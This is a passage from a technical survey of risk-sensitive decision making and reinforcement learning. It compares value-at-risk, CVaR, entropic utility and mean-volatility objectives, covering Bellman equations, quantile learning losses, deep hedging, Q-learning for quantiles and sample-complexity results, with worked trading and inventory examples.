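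Xia and Pan use the lower quantile, for which one plan has a strictly higher value-at-risk than another exactly when its chance of ending at or below the other's value-at-risk is less than p. This gives a policy iteration that computes the value-at-risk of the current plan and finds the plan with the smallest chance of ending at or below it. If that chance is less than p, the iteration switches to that plan. Otherwise the current plan is optimal. Every switch strictly raises the value-at-risk, so the procedure cannot cycle.

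For the trader with 20 days, start from the plan of buying a bond every day, which has a value of −164.

- Never buying has no chance of ending at −164 or below, so the trader switches to it. Its value is 0.
- The smallest chance of ending at 0 or below is 4%, from buying exactly one bond. This is less than 5%, so the trader switches again, and the value is 2.
- Ending above 2 requires at least two bonds and no default, because 19 days of gains bring in at most $38 and cannot make up for a loss of $100. The smallest chance of failing is 7.84%, and the search stops.

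The best plan for the total-return value therefore buys one bond over 20 days and loses $2.08 on average. The Bellman equation with VaR_5% gives a plan that buys a bond every day and loses $41.60 on average.

Xia and Pan find their policy iteration faster than the value iteration of Li and colleagues, but a single pass of the latter gives the best value at every level, which is useful to someone who hasn't yet decided between 1% and 5%. Xia and Pan also treat the quantile of the reward in a typical period over the long run, instead of the quantile of a total. In this case the inner problem minimises the fraction of periods with a reward at or below the target. It needs no extra state variable, and a fixed rule that depends only on the current state is optimal. For a total over a finite horizon, the best plan may have to depend on the history, which the remaining goal summarises in one number.

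Whichever variable the modeller adds, the total-return value does not distinguish between actions on some branches. If the trader's single bond defaults on the first day, the remaining goal is 102, which is out of reach, or, in the other formulation, the remaining risk level is 100%. From then on every action is equally good by the total-return value, including buying a bond on each of the remaining 19 days. A decision maker using these methods needs a second criterion for such branches, such as the average, as Manski proposed for breaking ties between quantiles.

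## Learning a quantile value function from data

So far, U has come from known probabilities. In practice, a trader or shopkeeper often has only a record of past states, actions, rewards and next states, and must estimate U[R + βf(S')] from these samples in every Bellman update.

A program can easily learn the average value of a state by nudging its estimate towards each new sample, because the errors of single samples cancel out over time. A quantile is harder to learn, because one sample gives little information about the worst 5% of cases. The program could simulate many next states from every state it visits and sort the results. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this nested simulation takes a lot of computation and may be impossible with real data, since every past trading day happened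 only once.

### A loss whose minimum is a quantile

Some functionals are the unique number that minimises an average loss, and statisticians call these elicitable. The mean minimises the average squared error, and a quantile minimises the average pinball loss. If y is the guess and x the outcome, the pinball loss is

- p × (x − y) if x is above y,
- (1 − p) × (y − x) if x is below y.

To see why the minimum is a quantile, raise the guess y by a tiny amount ε. Every outcome above y now costs pε less, and every outcome at or below y costs (1 − p)ε more. The average loss therefore changes by

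ε × [(1 − p) × P(X ≤ y) − p × P(X > y)] = ε × [P(X ≤ y) − p].

Raising the guess helps as long as P(X ≤ y) is below p, and hurts once it is above p.

Suppose the bookseller has recorded totals of −8, −2, 4, 10 and 16 dollars on five days, and wants to estimate the 30% quantile. For a guess of 4, the outcomes −8 and −2 add 0.7 × 12 and 0.7 × 6 to the quantile loss, and the outcomes 10 and 16 add 0.3 × 6 and 0.3 × 12. The total loss is 18, or 3.6 per day.

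| Guess y | −8 | −2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, p = 30% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The minimum is at −2, which is VaR_30%. At p = 20%, every guess from the lower quantile, −8, to the upper quantile, −2, has the same average loss of 2.4, so minimizing the loss does not identify the upper one.

A program can minimise this loss one sample at a time. When a new total R + βf(S') is above the current estimate for the state, the program raises the estimate by p times a small step. Otherwise, it lowers the estimate by (1 − p) times the step. At p = 5%, one downward move cancels nineteen upward ones, so the estimate settles where 5% of the totals fall below it.

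### Why CVaR needs a second number

CVaR is not elicitable on its own, meaning that there is no loss function whose average is always minimised by the CVaR. The average loss under a mixture of two distributions is the mixture of their average losses, so a guess that minimises the average loss for both distributions also minimises it for any mixture of them. An elicitable functional that gives two distributions the same value must therefore give that value to their mixtures too, and CVaR does not always do this.

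CVaR breaks this rule. At p = 50%, a sure payment of 0 has a CVaR of 0. So does a bet that loses 10 with probability 25% and wins 10 otherwise, since its worst half consists equally of losses and wins. If a fair coin decides between the payment and the bet, the result is −10 with probability 12.5%, 0 with probability 50% and 10 with probability 37.5%. The CVaR of this mixture is −2.5, the average of its worst half.

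CVaR becomes elicitable together with value-at-risk. Coache and colleagues use a family of losses, due to earlier statistical work, whose minimum is the pair (VaR, CVaR), provided the quantile is unique. The link between the two is already visible in the pinball loss, which satisfies

smallest average pinball loss = p × (E[X] − CVaR_p(X)).

For the five totals, the mean is 4 and the smallest loss is 3.0, so CVaR_30% is 4 − 3.0/0.3 = −6. Averaging the worst 30% directly gives the same value, since it consists of −8 with weight 20% and −2 with weight 10%. Value-at-risk is the guess that gives the smallest loss, while CVaR is calculated from the size of that loss. This difference determines which learning algorithms work for each.

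### One objective for the hedge and an auxiliary number

*Deep Bellman Hedging* uses an actor-critic method, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses the trades and another, the critic, estimates the value function. Buehler and colleagues restrict it to optimized certainty equivalents, U(X) = sup over y of E[u(X + y)] − y. They start from V = 0, which values every portfolio at its book value, and then alternate between training the actor and training the critic.

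1. The actor's network π gives a trade for each portfolio and market state, and an auxiliary network gives a number y. Training adjusts both to maximise one average over the sampled states, E[u(R + βV(S') + y) − y].
2. The critic fits a new V to the sampled values of u(R + βV(S') + y) − y by least squares.

The actor's step can combine the searches for the best trade and the best y because both are maximisations. Its objective is an ordinary average, so one recorded next day per portfolio is enough. One is also enough for the critic, since least squares recovers an average from single samples.

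The paper's formulas place the reward R outside u. This must be a slip, because with V = 0 the first round would then maximise the average reward and ignore risk.

For training data, Buehler and colleagues pick a random past day, form a random mix of the instruments on the books that day, and look up what the mix was worth a day later, so they don't need a market simulator. They describe each mix by features such as its book value and its sensitivities to market prices. These features must add up across instruments, or the program would have to recompute them for every mix. They note that value-at-risk figures do not add up this way.

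Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same method for the total-return value. They fix the auxiliary number, add the accumulated cost to the state, solve an ordinary dynamic program for an average, and search for the best auxiliary number. Their general upper bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the steepest slope of the function inside the average. For CVaR_5% that slope is 20, so the bound is 400 times larger than with a slope of 1.

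### Why the algorithm does not cover value-at-risk

An optimized certainty equivalent is always concave. If y₁ is the best number for X₁ and y₂ is the best for X₂, then for any mixture of X₁ and X₂ we can choose the same mixture of y₁ and y₂. Because u is concave, this choice gives at least the same mixture of the two utilities. Value-at-risk is not concave, as the two bonds showed, so no concave u produces it.

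Giving up the concavity of u would not help, because no function h makes value-at-risk the highest value over y of E[h(X, y)]. Suppose one did, and consider a ticket that pays $1 with probability 95% and nothing otherwise. For each y, the average is 0.95 h(1, y) + 0.05 h(0, y). This is at most 0.95 times the value-at-risk of a sure dollar, which is 1, plus 0.05 times the value-at-risk of nothing, which is 0. The ticket's value-at-risk would then be at most 0.95, but its VaR_5% is 1. The training method that comes with the convergence theorem therefore does not cover value-at-risk, although the theorem does.

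A quantile does appear inside the CVaR version. There, u(x) is min(x, 0)/p, and writing q for −y turns the objective into

q − (1/p) × E[the amount by which X falls short of q].

The objective changes at a rate of 1 − P(X < q)/p as q increases, so it rises until P(X < q) reaches p. This makes the best q VaR_p(X) and the best y −VaR_p(X). A hedging program trained on CVaR therefore also produces a value-at-risk figure for every state.

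However, that figure is for the position that is best under CVaR. With the two bonds, the CVaR_5% program puts half the money in each and learns y = 49, because the mix has a VaR_5% of −49. A trader who maximises value-at-risk would hold a single bond, which has a VaR_5% of 2.

### Improving a quantile by small steps

The alternative is to train the actor and critic on separate objectives. The critic fits a quantile with the pinball loss, and the actor changes its trades to raise that quantile. Updating the actor therefore requires the gradient of the quantile with respect to the actor's parameters θ.

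Write F(z; θ) for the chance that the outcome is at most z, f for its density, and q(θ) for the p-quantile. By definition F(q(θ); θ) = p for every θ, so the left side cannot change when θ does. Differentiating gives

∇q = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ).

The density in the denominator of the quantile gradient converts a change in probability into a change in dollars. Suppose a better hedge lowers the chance of ending below the current quantile by one percentage point. The quantile rises by 10 cents if the density there is 0.1 per dollar, and by $10 if it is 0.001 per dollar. Where data are thin, the estimated density is small and uncertain, so the estimated gradient can be very wrong. The bonds have no density because their outcomes are a few separate numbers.

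Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, avoid estimating the density when the objective is the total-return value. A density is never negative, so dividing by it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Their method tracks the quantile with the pinball step described above. Whenever a run ends at or below the tracked quantile, the method makes that run's actions less likely. The quantile estimate moves faster than the policy so that it can keep up with policy changes. In simulated investment and inventory problems, the method reached better quantiles than existing algorithms. However, it needs a lot of data, because at p = 5% only about one run in twenty changes the policy.

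Leaving out the density works less well in a Bellman equation, where every state has its own quantile and density. If one network chooses the actions in all states, the omission changes how much each state counts in training, and the combined step may then point in a different direction from the true gradient.

*Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution (2025)* trains an actor and a critic directly on the nested quantile objective. The critic learns a grid of quantile levels at once, with a penalty when its estimate for a higher level falls below its estimate for a lower one. In theory, the critic converges to the best approximation in its function class, and the actor converges to a point where no small change improves the targeted quantile. For value-at-risk, that point can be a local optimum that is not global.

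### How much data a quantile needs

The density also determines the sampling error. Among n independent samples, the fraction below the true quantile has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the density converts this into an error in the quantile:

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the 5% quantile is 0.103/σ, so the standard error of the estimated quantile is about 2.1σ/√n, compared with σ/√n for the mean.

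| Estimate, normal data | Standard error | Samples needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 σ/√n | 1 |
| Median | 1.25 σ/√n | 1.6 |
| VaR_5% | 2.11 σ/√n | 4.5 |
| CVaR_5% | 2.47 σ/√n | 6.1 |
| VaR_1% | 3.73 σ/√n | 13.9 |

CVaR_5% needs more data than VaR_5% here, so the reason to use it as a training objective is its gradient, not a smaller sampling error.

The maximisation in the Bellman equation turns these errors into an upward bias, because it often picks an action whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten actions have the same true VaR_5%, and the program estimates each from 1,000 separate normal samples with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate is then too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 0.10σ. If this happens in every state, cash-invariance carries the error forward from round to round, making the solution too high by 0.10σ/(1 − β). At β = 0.95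 that is about 2σ, compared with about 1σ if the program estimated means instead.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives (2026)* describes how, when outcomes are discrete, a small estimation error can push probability across the target quantile and sharply change a policy's value. The $6 drop in the bookseller's VaR_10% was an example. To address this, the paper optimises a smoothed version of the quantile.

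*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact quantile as its objective. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and plans for the most favourable model within a margin of error of those estimates, which leads it to explore actions for which it has little data. The analysis depends on a constant that measures how sensitive the quantile is to changes in the model.

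### Q-learning for quantiles

Q-learning is a standard way to solve a Bellman equation without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each observed transition it moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) extended Q-learning to nested values for a family of monotone and cash-invariant functionals. Each functional gives the largest m for which the average of u(X − m) is at least a level x₀. If u jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and x₀ is 1 − p, this is VaR_p. But the paper's convergence proof does not cover VaR, because it requires the slope of u to stay between two positive constants. A step function is flat except at the jump, where it is infinitely steep.

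Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, solved this problem for the total-return value. As in the earlier decomposition, the state includes the remaining risk level. That decomposition needs the transition probabilities to divide the level among the next states. The new version replaces the division by a random draw:

Q(s, p, a) = VaR_p[R + β × max over a' of Q(S', u, a')], with u uniform between 0 and 1.

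This gives the same answer because the best value in a next state never falls as its level rises, so it is below a target z exactly when u is below the smallest level that reaches z. The chance of a shortfall is therefore the probability-weighted average of these smallest levels, which is the quantity that the decomposition's budget constrains. A program can learn from single transitions by drawing u or by averaging over a grid of levels.

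When outcomes are discrete, the pinball loss can still have a whole interval of minimizers, and the learned values may drift within it. Hau and colleagues replace the pinball loss with a soft-quantile loss, which is a parabola within a small distance κ of zero and curves slightly upwards beyond that. This loss always has a unique minimizer and approaches the pinball loss as κ shrinks.

They prove that the learned values converge with probability one under these assumptions:

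- there are finitely many states, actions and periods, and rewards are bounded;
- the observed transitions follow the true probabilities;
- the step sizes for every combination of period, state, level and action add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum, which requires endless visits to each combination.

The limit is the solution for the soft loss on the chosen grid, not the exact quantile. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. At p = 5% and κ = 0.0001, the steepest curvature allowed by the bounds is 1.9 billion times the flattest, which makes fast convergence hard to guarantee. In the experiments, the learned values still approached those from dynamic programming for every κ tested, including zero.

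They also tested policies on seven small problems, each with 100 periods and a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows the 25% quantile of the discounted total for five of these problems, estimated from 10,000 runs per policy. The first row comes from the dynamic program with 4,096 risk levels.

| Method | Cliff walk | Inventory | Machine replacement | River swim | Gambler's ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
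| Total-return VaR | −9.11 | 237.05 | −2.84 | 50.0 | 4.78 |
| Nested VaR | −86.10 | 202.49 | −20.00 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
| Expected value | −9.72 | 234.60 | −2.95 | 32.8 | 3.14 |

An older distributional method learns all the quantiles of the return but does not choose a separate best action for each risk level. It scored −18.21 on machine replacement and 0 on gambler's ruin.

The expected-value policy beat nested VaR on five of the seven problems. The test scored every policy on the quantile of the total, which the nested method does not optimize, so the result does not show that the method failed to solve its own Bellman equation.

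*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients (2026)* builds on this update and uses quantile gradients to help train policies for CVaR.

### A value-at-risk network plus an excess network

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) applies the joint loss for value-at-risk and CVaR to a large hedging problem. A trader sells a one-year call option on a basket of four bank stocks and trades the stocks on each of 252 days, paying 0.1% on each trade. The objective is the nested CVaR.

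For each day, one network estimates the value-at-risk and another estimates the excess, the nonnegative amount by which CVaR falls below the value-at-risk. The value function is the value-at-risk minus the excess.

The actor's gradient averages over the outcomes worse than the value-at-risk, weighted by how far they fall short, and contains no density. CVaR is the maximum over q of the formula given earlier, so a small error around the best q barely changes the result. The value-at-risk network only marks where the tail begins. Without the excess network, the critic would estimate a nested value-at-risk, and the actor would again need the quantile gradient with its density.

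The density still affects the critic. Zhang and Godin calculate that the curvature of the joint loss in the value-at-risk direction is proportional to the density at the quantile. Where the density is low, the loss is nearly flat and training converges slowly to the minimum.

With the usual logarithmic loss, the curvature in the CVaR direction is also inversely proportional to the square of the value's distance from a fixed offset, so it is 100 times smaller at a distance of 100 than at 10. Nested CVaR adds up a bad result for each day, so the values grow large as training works backwards from the expiry date.

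Zhang and Godin's remedy is to split the year into blocks and train them from the last to the first. In each block they shift the value function by a constant, which brings the targets back to the region where the loss is well curved. Because of cash-invariance, the shift does not change the best trades, and the program can remove it afterwards.

Training tended to diverge without the shift, whether the daily networks were trained all at once or backwards in sequence. Training also diverged with the shift when a single network covered the whole year. It converged only with both the shift and a separate pair of networks for each day.

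A second critic, trained by nested simulation on the finished policy, served as a check on the first. At the 5% level, the logarithmic loss gave a nested CVaR of −137.5, against −150.2 from simulation. A loss that levels off for large values gave −108.2, against −153.8 from simulation on the policy trained with that loss, so it understated the risk by about 30%. The option cost about $12, and the nested CVaR was more than eight times as large as the total-return CVaR of a policy trained on total-return CVaR.

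The logarithmic loss and similar ones gave better hedges at the 5% and 2.5% levels, while losses that level off did better at 7.5% and 1%. Zhang and Godin suggest that extreme samples are so rare at 1% that a sensitive loss responds too strongly to them. Zhang and Godin fixed the random seed and report one result for each combination, so some of these differences may come from the particular run.

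| CVaR_5% of the hedging result, in dollars | Full year | Six months | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on nested CVaR_5%, logarithmic loss | −4.89 | −3.64 | −3.58 |
| Trained on total-return CVaR_5% | −4.16 | −4.35 | −4.63 |

The policy trained on the total did better over the full year and gained $0.22 on average, while the nested policy lost $1.11. The nested policy did better over the shorter periods because it controls risk every day instead of relying on later gains to offset earlier losses.

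## Entropic utility and conditional value-at-risk as concave alternatives

Entropic utility and CVaR are monotone, cash-invariant and concave, whereas value-at-risk is not concave and mean-volatility is not monotone. With bounded rewards, value iteration therefore converges at rate β for both, and the utility of a mixture of two positions is never below the weighted average of their utilities. Both measures have drawbacks, which appear mainly with rare losses and over long horizons.

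### Formulas and proofs

Entropic utility is

U(X) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)].

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, treat the entropic utility as the optimized certainty equivalent of u(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ. The y that maximizes E[u(X + y)] − y makes the expectation of exp(−γ(X + y)) equal to 1. E[u(X + y)] is then zero, leaving −y, which equals the formula above. The logarithm that Buehler and colleagues leave out therefore comes from maximizing over y.

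The three properties follow from the exponential.

- If every outcome rises, exp(−γX) falls in every outcome. Its average falls too, so U rises.
- Adding a known sum c multiplies the average by exp(−γc). The logarithm turns this factor into a gain of exactly c.
- For a mixture, exp(−γ(αX + (1 − α)Y)) is the product of exp(−γX)^α and exp(−γY)^(1−α). By Hölder's inequality, the average of this product is at most E[exp(−γX)]^α × E[exp(−γY)]^(1−α). Taking −(1/γ) log of both sides gives concavity.

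For small γ, entropic utility is close to the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, and for normal distributions the two are equal.

CVaR_p is the average of VaR_u over levels u from 0 to p, so it inherits monotonicity, cash-invariance and positive homogeneity from value-at-risk. Its concavity follows from a second formula.

### The lowest value over probability models

Recall that CVaR_p is the lowest average payoff over the models Q that multiply no event's probability under the true model P by more than 1/p:

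CVaR_p(X) = min over allowed Q of E_Q[X].

The most damaging choice of new probabilities multiplies the original probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/p until the new ones add up to 1. The worst fraction p of outcomes then has all the probability, so the new average is the average of that fraction.

For the bookseller's four-copy order at p = 25%, Q may multiply each probability by at most 4. The average is lowest when Q raises the probabilities of −8 and −2 from 10% to 40% each, leaving 20% for 4. This lowest average, −3.2, is the CVaR_25%.

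Concavity follows, because a single Q has to serve both parts of a mixture.

Entropic utility replaces the limit with a charge:

U(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X] + (1/γ) × KL(Q, P).

KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy, the average under Q of log(dQ/dP). It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. To prove the formula, let Q* be the model that multiplies the probability of each outcome x by exp(−γx)/E[exp(−γX)]. For any Q,

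KL(Q, Q*) = KL(Q, P) + γE_Q[X] + log E[exp(−γX)].

The left side is never negative, and it is zero at Q = Q*. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives the result.

For the four-copy order with γ = 0.1, Q* raises the chance of a day without customers from 10% to 35% and lowers the chance of selling out from 40% to 13%. The average total falls from $8.20 to $0.85, and adding the charge of $3.72 gives a utility of 4.57. Ordering three copies is better, with a utility of 5.57. Under CVaR_25%, the best order is one copy, with a value of 1.6.

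### A game against nature

Putting the formula for CVaR into the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = sup over actions a of min over Q of E_Q[R + βV(S') | s].

Bäuerle and Glauner interpret this as a game against nature. In each state, the decision maker acts first, then nature observes the action and chooses the worst allowed distribution. For coherent measures such as CVaR, they prove under mild extra conditions that the nested value equals the lowest expected discounted total over all of nature's strategies. This gives the nested value a meaning over the whole horizon, which partly answers the complaint that nested measures are hard to interpret.

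Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the same connection for gains and compares the limits on nature. Under nested CVaR, nature may multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/p in every period. Under total-return CVaR, the product of these factors along any path must stay at or below 1/p. With p = 5% and 20 periods, nature can make a path at most 20 times as likely in the total-return game, and up to 20^20 (about 10^26) times as likely in the nested game. Because the total-return limit applies to the whole path, what nature may do today depends on what it did before, so a Bellman equation in the state s alone no longer works.

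Entropic utility avoids this conflict when there is no discounting. The relative entropy of a whole path is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps, so the total penalty for changing the probabilities is the same whether it is applied to the whole path at once or step by step.

### What CVaR costs

CVaR is a natural substitute for value-at-risk because, among concave monetary utilities that depend only on the distribution, it is the highest that never exceeds value-at-risk at the same level. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this without requiring that the utilities depend only on the distribution, but the requirement is necessary because value-at-risk is itself a maximum of concave utilities that depend on particular events.

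The Basel Committee's revised market risk standard replaced value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, or CVaR_2.5%, as the basis for capital requirements under banks' own models. Committee members were due to apply the standard from January 1, 2023, but several jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United Kingdom, postponed it.

Estimating CVaR requires data from beyond the quantile. Suppose a position has a 0.1% daily chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The possible loss lowers its CVaR_5% by $200, but 37% of 1,000-day records contain no such loss and would give an estimate of zero. VaR_5% is zero, and its estimate would be zero whether or not the loss appears in the record.

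Nested CVaR can also be extremely cautious. Suppose a contract loses $100 only if five independent events, each with a 5% chance, happen on five successive days, which has a probability of one in 3.2 million. After four of the events, the worst 5% of outcomes consists entirely of the loss, so the contract is worth −$100. A day earlier, there is a 5% chance of reaching that state, so the contract is again worth −$100, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Its nested CVaR_5% is therefore −$100, while its total-return CVaR_5% is less than a tenth of a cent below zero.

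The trader who holds a risky bond on each of 20 days faces the same problem in a milder form. The bond's one-day CVaR_5% of −79.6, summed over the 20 days, gives a nested value of −1,592, while the CVaR_5% of the 20-day total is about −271.

A less strict daily level can reduce the gap, but no single level closes it for every position. With a daily level of 86%, the product of nature's factors over 20 days is at most 20, as in the total-return game. The nested value is then only −55, because nature cannot concentrate its interference on a few days. The nested value matches −271 at a daily level of about 26%. For normally distributed daily results with mean zero, the matching level is about 72%.

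### What entropic utility costs

Entropic utility penalises large losses so heavily that their probability hardly matters. If a position loses L with probability q and otherwise pays nothing, its utility for large L is about −L + (1/γ) log(1/q). With γ = 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 has the same entropic utility as a certain loss of $862. The position's CVaR_5% is −2 cents, and its VaR_5% is zero.

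A short position in a Black–Scholes stock has an entropic utility of minus infinity. Tomorrow's stock price is lognormal, proportional to exp(σZ) with Z normal, and a trader who owes one share loses this price. The utility therefore depends on the average of an exponential of an exponential of Z, which grows much faster than the normal density shrinks. This average is infinite for every γ > 0 and for a position of any size. An estimate from historical data is finite because the recorded losses are finite, but the few worst days largely determine it.

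Entropic utility gives too little weight to large gains. Since exp(−γx) is never negative, a chance q of winning any prize, and otherwise nothing, is worth at most −(1/γ) log(1 − q). With γ = 0.1 per dollar, an even chance of winning $1 million is worth less than a certain $7.

Buehler and colleagues list two optimized certainty equivalents with milder penalties. One keeps the exponential for gains but penalises losses quadratically, so it is finite for any loss with a finite variance, including the short stock position. The other uses a function u whose slope never exceeds 2, so it is finite for any loss with a finite mean. Their theorem and training method apply to both, but neither is time-consistent.

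### Position size

Multiplying a position by n changes the risk aversion that applies to it:

U_γ(nX) = n × U_{nγ}(X),

where the subscript is the risk aversion. A position ten times as large therefore faces ten times the risk aversion per dollar. A modeller has to choose γ in units of one over money, and a value that suits a small shop is far too strict for a bank.

This also prevents the unlimited positions that value-at-risk and CVaR can lead to. For a trade with normally distributed profit, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the entropic utility of n copies is nμ − γn²σ²/2, which is highest at n = μ/(γσ²). With γ = 0.1, the earlier trader, who can sell insurance against an event with a 4% chance, sells none if the price is 4 cents or less per dollar of cover, $2.34 of cover at 5 cents and about $46 at 80 cents.

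### Discounting weakens later risk aversion

A discount factor is also a multiplier, so it changes the risk aversion in the same way. For a reward R_t that arrives after t periods,

U_γ(β^t R_t) = β^t × U_{γβ^t}(R_t).

The effective risk aversion for that reward is γβ^t. With β = 0.95, it falls to about half of γ after 14 periods and to a tenth after 45.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate the effect with an example from Jaquette (1976). With γ = 1 and β = 1/2, a person chooses between two gambles every second period. The bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. At the first choice, the cautious gamble has a utility of 1.10 and the bold one 0.68. Two periods later, the effective risk aversion is 1/4, and the bold gamble has the higher utility, 1.52 against 1.26. The total-return value is highest when the person chooses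 the cautious gamble once and the bold one every time after that.

If the person starts afresh at the second choice, with γ = 1 again, the cautious gamble looks better. The nested value resets γ in this way at every step, so it leads to the cautious gamble every time. To carry out the original plan, the modeller adds the accumulated discount z to the state:

V(s, z) = sup over actions a of U_γ[zR + V(S', βz)].

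Since z changes by a fixed rule, it is much simpler than the extra variables that value-at-risk needs. Jaquette also proved that with finitely many states, the best plan eventually uses a single decision rule.

The difference comes from the penalty for changing probabilities in the game against nature. In the total-return game, nature faces the full penalty at every date. In the nested game, the Bellman equation discounts the penalty along with the rewards, so nature faces a smaller penalty at late dates. The nested value is therefore lower than the total-return value, as it was for the two-state chain.

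### General discounting

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine optimized certainty equivalents with other ways of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, but delaying it from day 9 to day 10 reduces its weight by only an eleventh. A person may then prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365.

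In one example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets at increasing distances. The targets pay, in order, 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, with equal odds where there are two outcomes. The example combines three objectives (the average, and entropic utility at γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5) with two kinds of discounting (exponential at 0.8, and hyperbolic), and each of the six combinations has a different best target. As risk aversion increases, the agent chooses the second, third and fourth targets under exponential discounting, and the first, fifth and sixth under hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is steeper over short delays, which draws the risk-neutral agent to the nearest gamble, and less steep over long ones, so a risk-averse agent waits for a safer payoff.

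The one-step discount factor rises towards 1 as time passes, so no constant below 1 bounds it and the contraction proof for the Bellman equation fails. Moghimi and colleagues therefore solve finite-horizon problems backwards from the end, including the date and the accumulated reward in the state.

For infinite horizons, smooth utilities provably become risk-neutral in the long run under regularity conditions. A plan can therefore follow the person's risk and time preferences up to a chosen date, then switch to a fixed risk-neutral rule with exponential discounting, and the resulting error has a known bound.

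For entropic utility with exponential discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from ignoring risk after T periods by γβ^(2T)/(8(1 − β)²). For γ = 1, β = 0.95 and T = 100, the bound is 0.0018, on a scale where total discounted rewards range from 0 to 20.

### Learning the entropic value from data

The nested entropic equation is a contraction, but estimating its solution from data can take very large samples. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study how to learn from a fixed record of past transitions. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, lowers the rewards where data are scarce, and then runs value iteration.

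They also prove a lower bound that holds for any algorithm. Up to constants, it is the number of samples that a risk-neutral program needs, multiplied by

(e^x + e^(−x) − 2)/x², where x = γ/(1 − β).

With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, x is 2 and the factor is only 1.4. With γ = 1, x is 20 and the factor is about 1.2 million. Their algorithm needs more samples than the lower bound, but its requirement grows with the same exponential. The requirement grows this fast because a total can vary by as much as 1/(1 − β), and a loss of that size affects the entropic value even if its probability is close to e^(−x), so the record has to be long enough to contain such events. The bounds also apply to risk-seeking decision makers, because rare large gains matter to them in the same way.

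Numerical problems can arise even with plenty of data. Many programs fit exp(−γV) by least squares, which weights small errors in V by exp(−2γV). With γ = 1, an error in a state worth 0 counts about 485 million times as much as the same error in a state worth 10, although by cash-invariance the level of V should not matter.

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, use a loss that depends only on the difference between the estimate v and the sampled total Y:

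exp(γ(v − Y)) − γ(v − Y) − 1.

The slope of the expected loss in v is γ × (E[exp(γ(v − Y))] − 1). It is zero exactly when v = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γY)], so the entropic utility minimizes the expected loss and is therefore elicitable. This loss outperformed the alternatives in trading and hedging problems with known solutions and in a harder combinatorial problem. It still grows exponentially when a sampled total falls far below the estimate, so rare, very low totals remain hard to learn from.

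### The five functionals compared

Mean-volatility is not elicitable. With λ = 1, a certain payment of 0 and a fair coin toss that pays 2 or nothing both have a utility of 0. If a second fair coin decides between them, the mixture pays 2 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise, and its utility is −0.37. An elicitable functional would also give this mixture a value of 0. Mean-volatility is not time-consistent either, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent results is smaller than the sum of their standard deviations.

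| Functional U | Monotone | Cash-invariant | Concave | Positively homogeneous | Time-consistent | Elicitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-volatility | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Value-at-risk | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes, if the quantile is unique |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | only together with value-at-risk |
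| Entropic utility | yes | yes | yes | no | only without discounting | yes |
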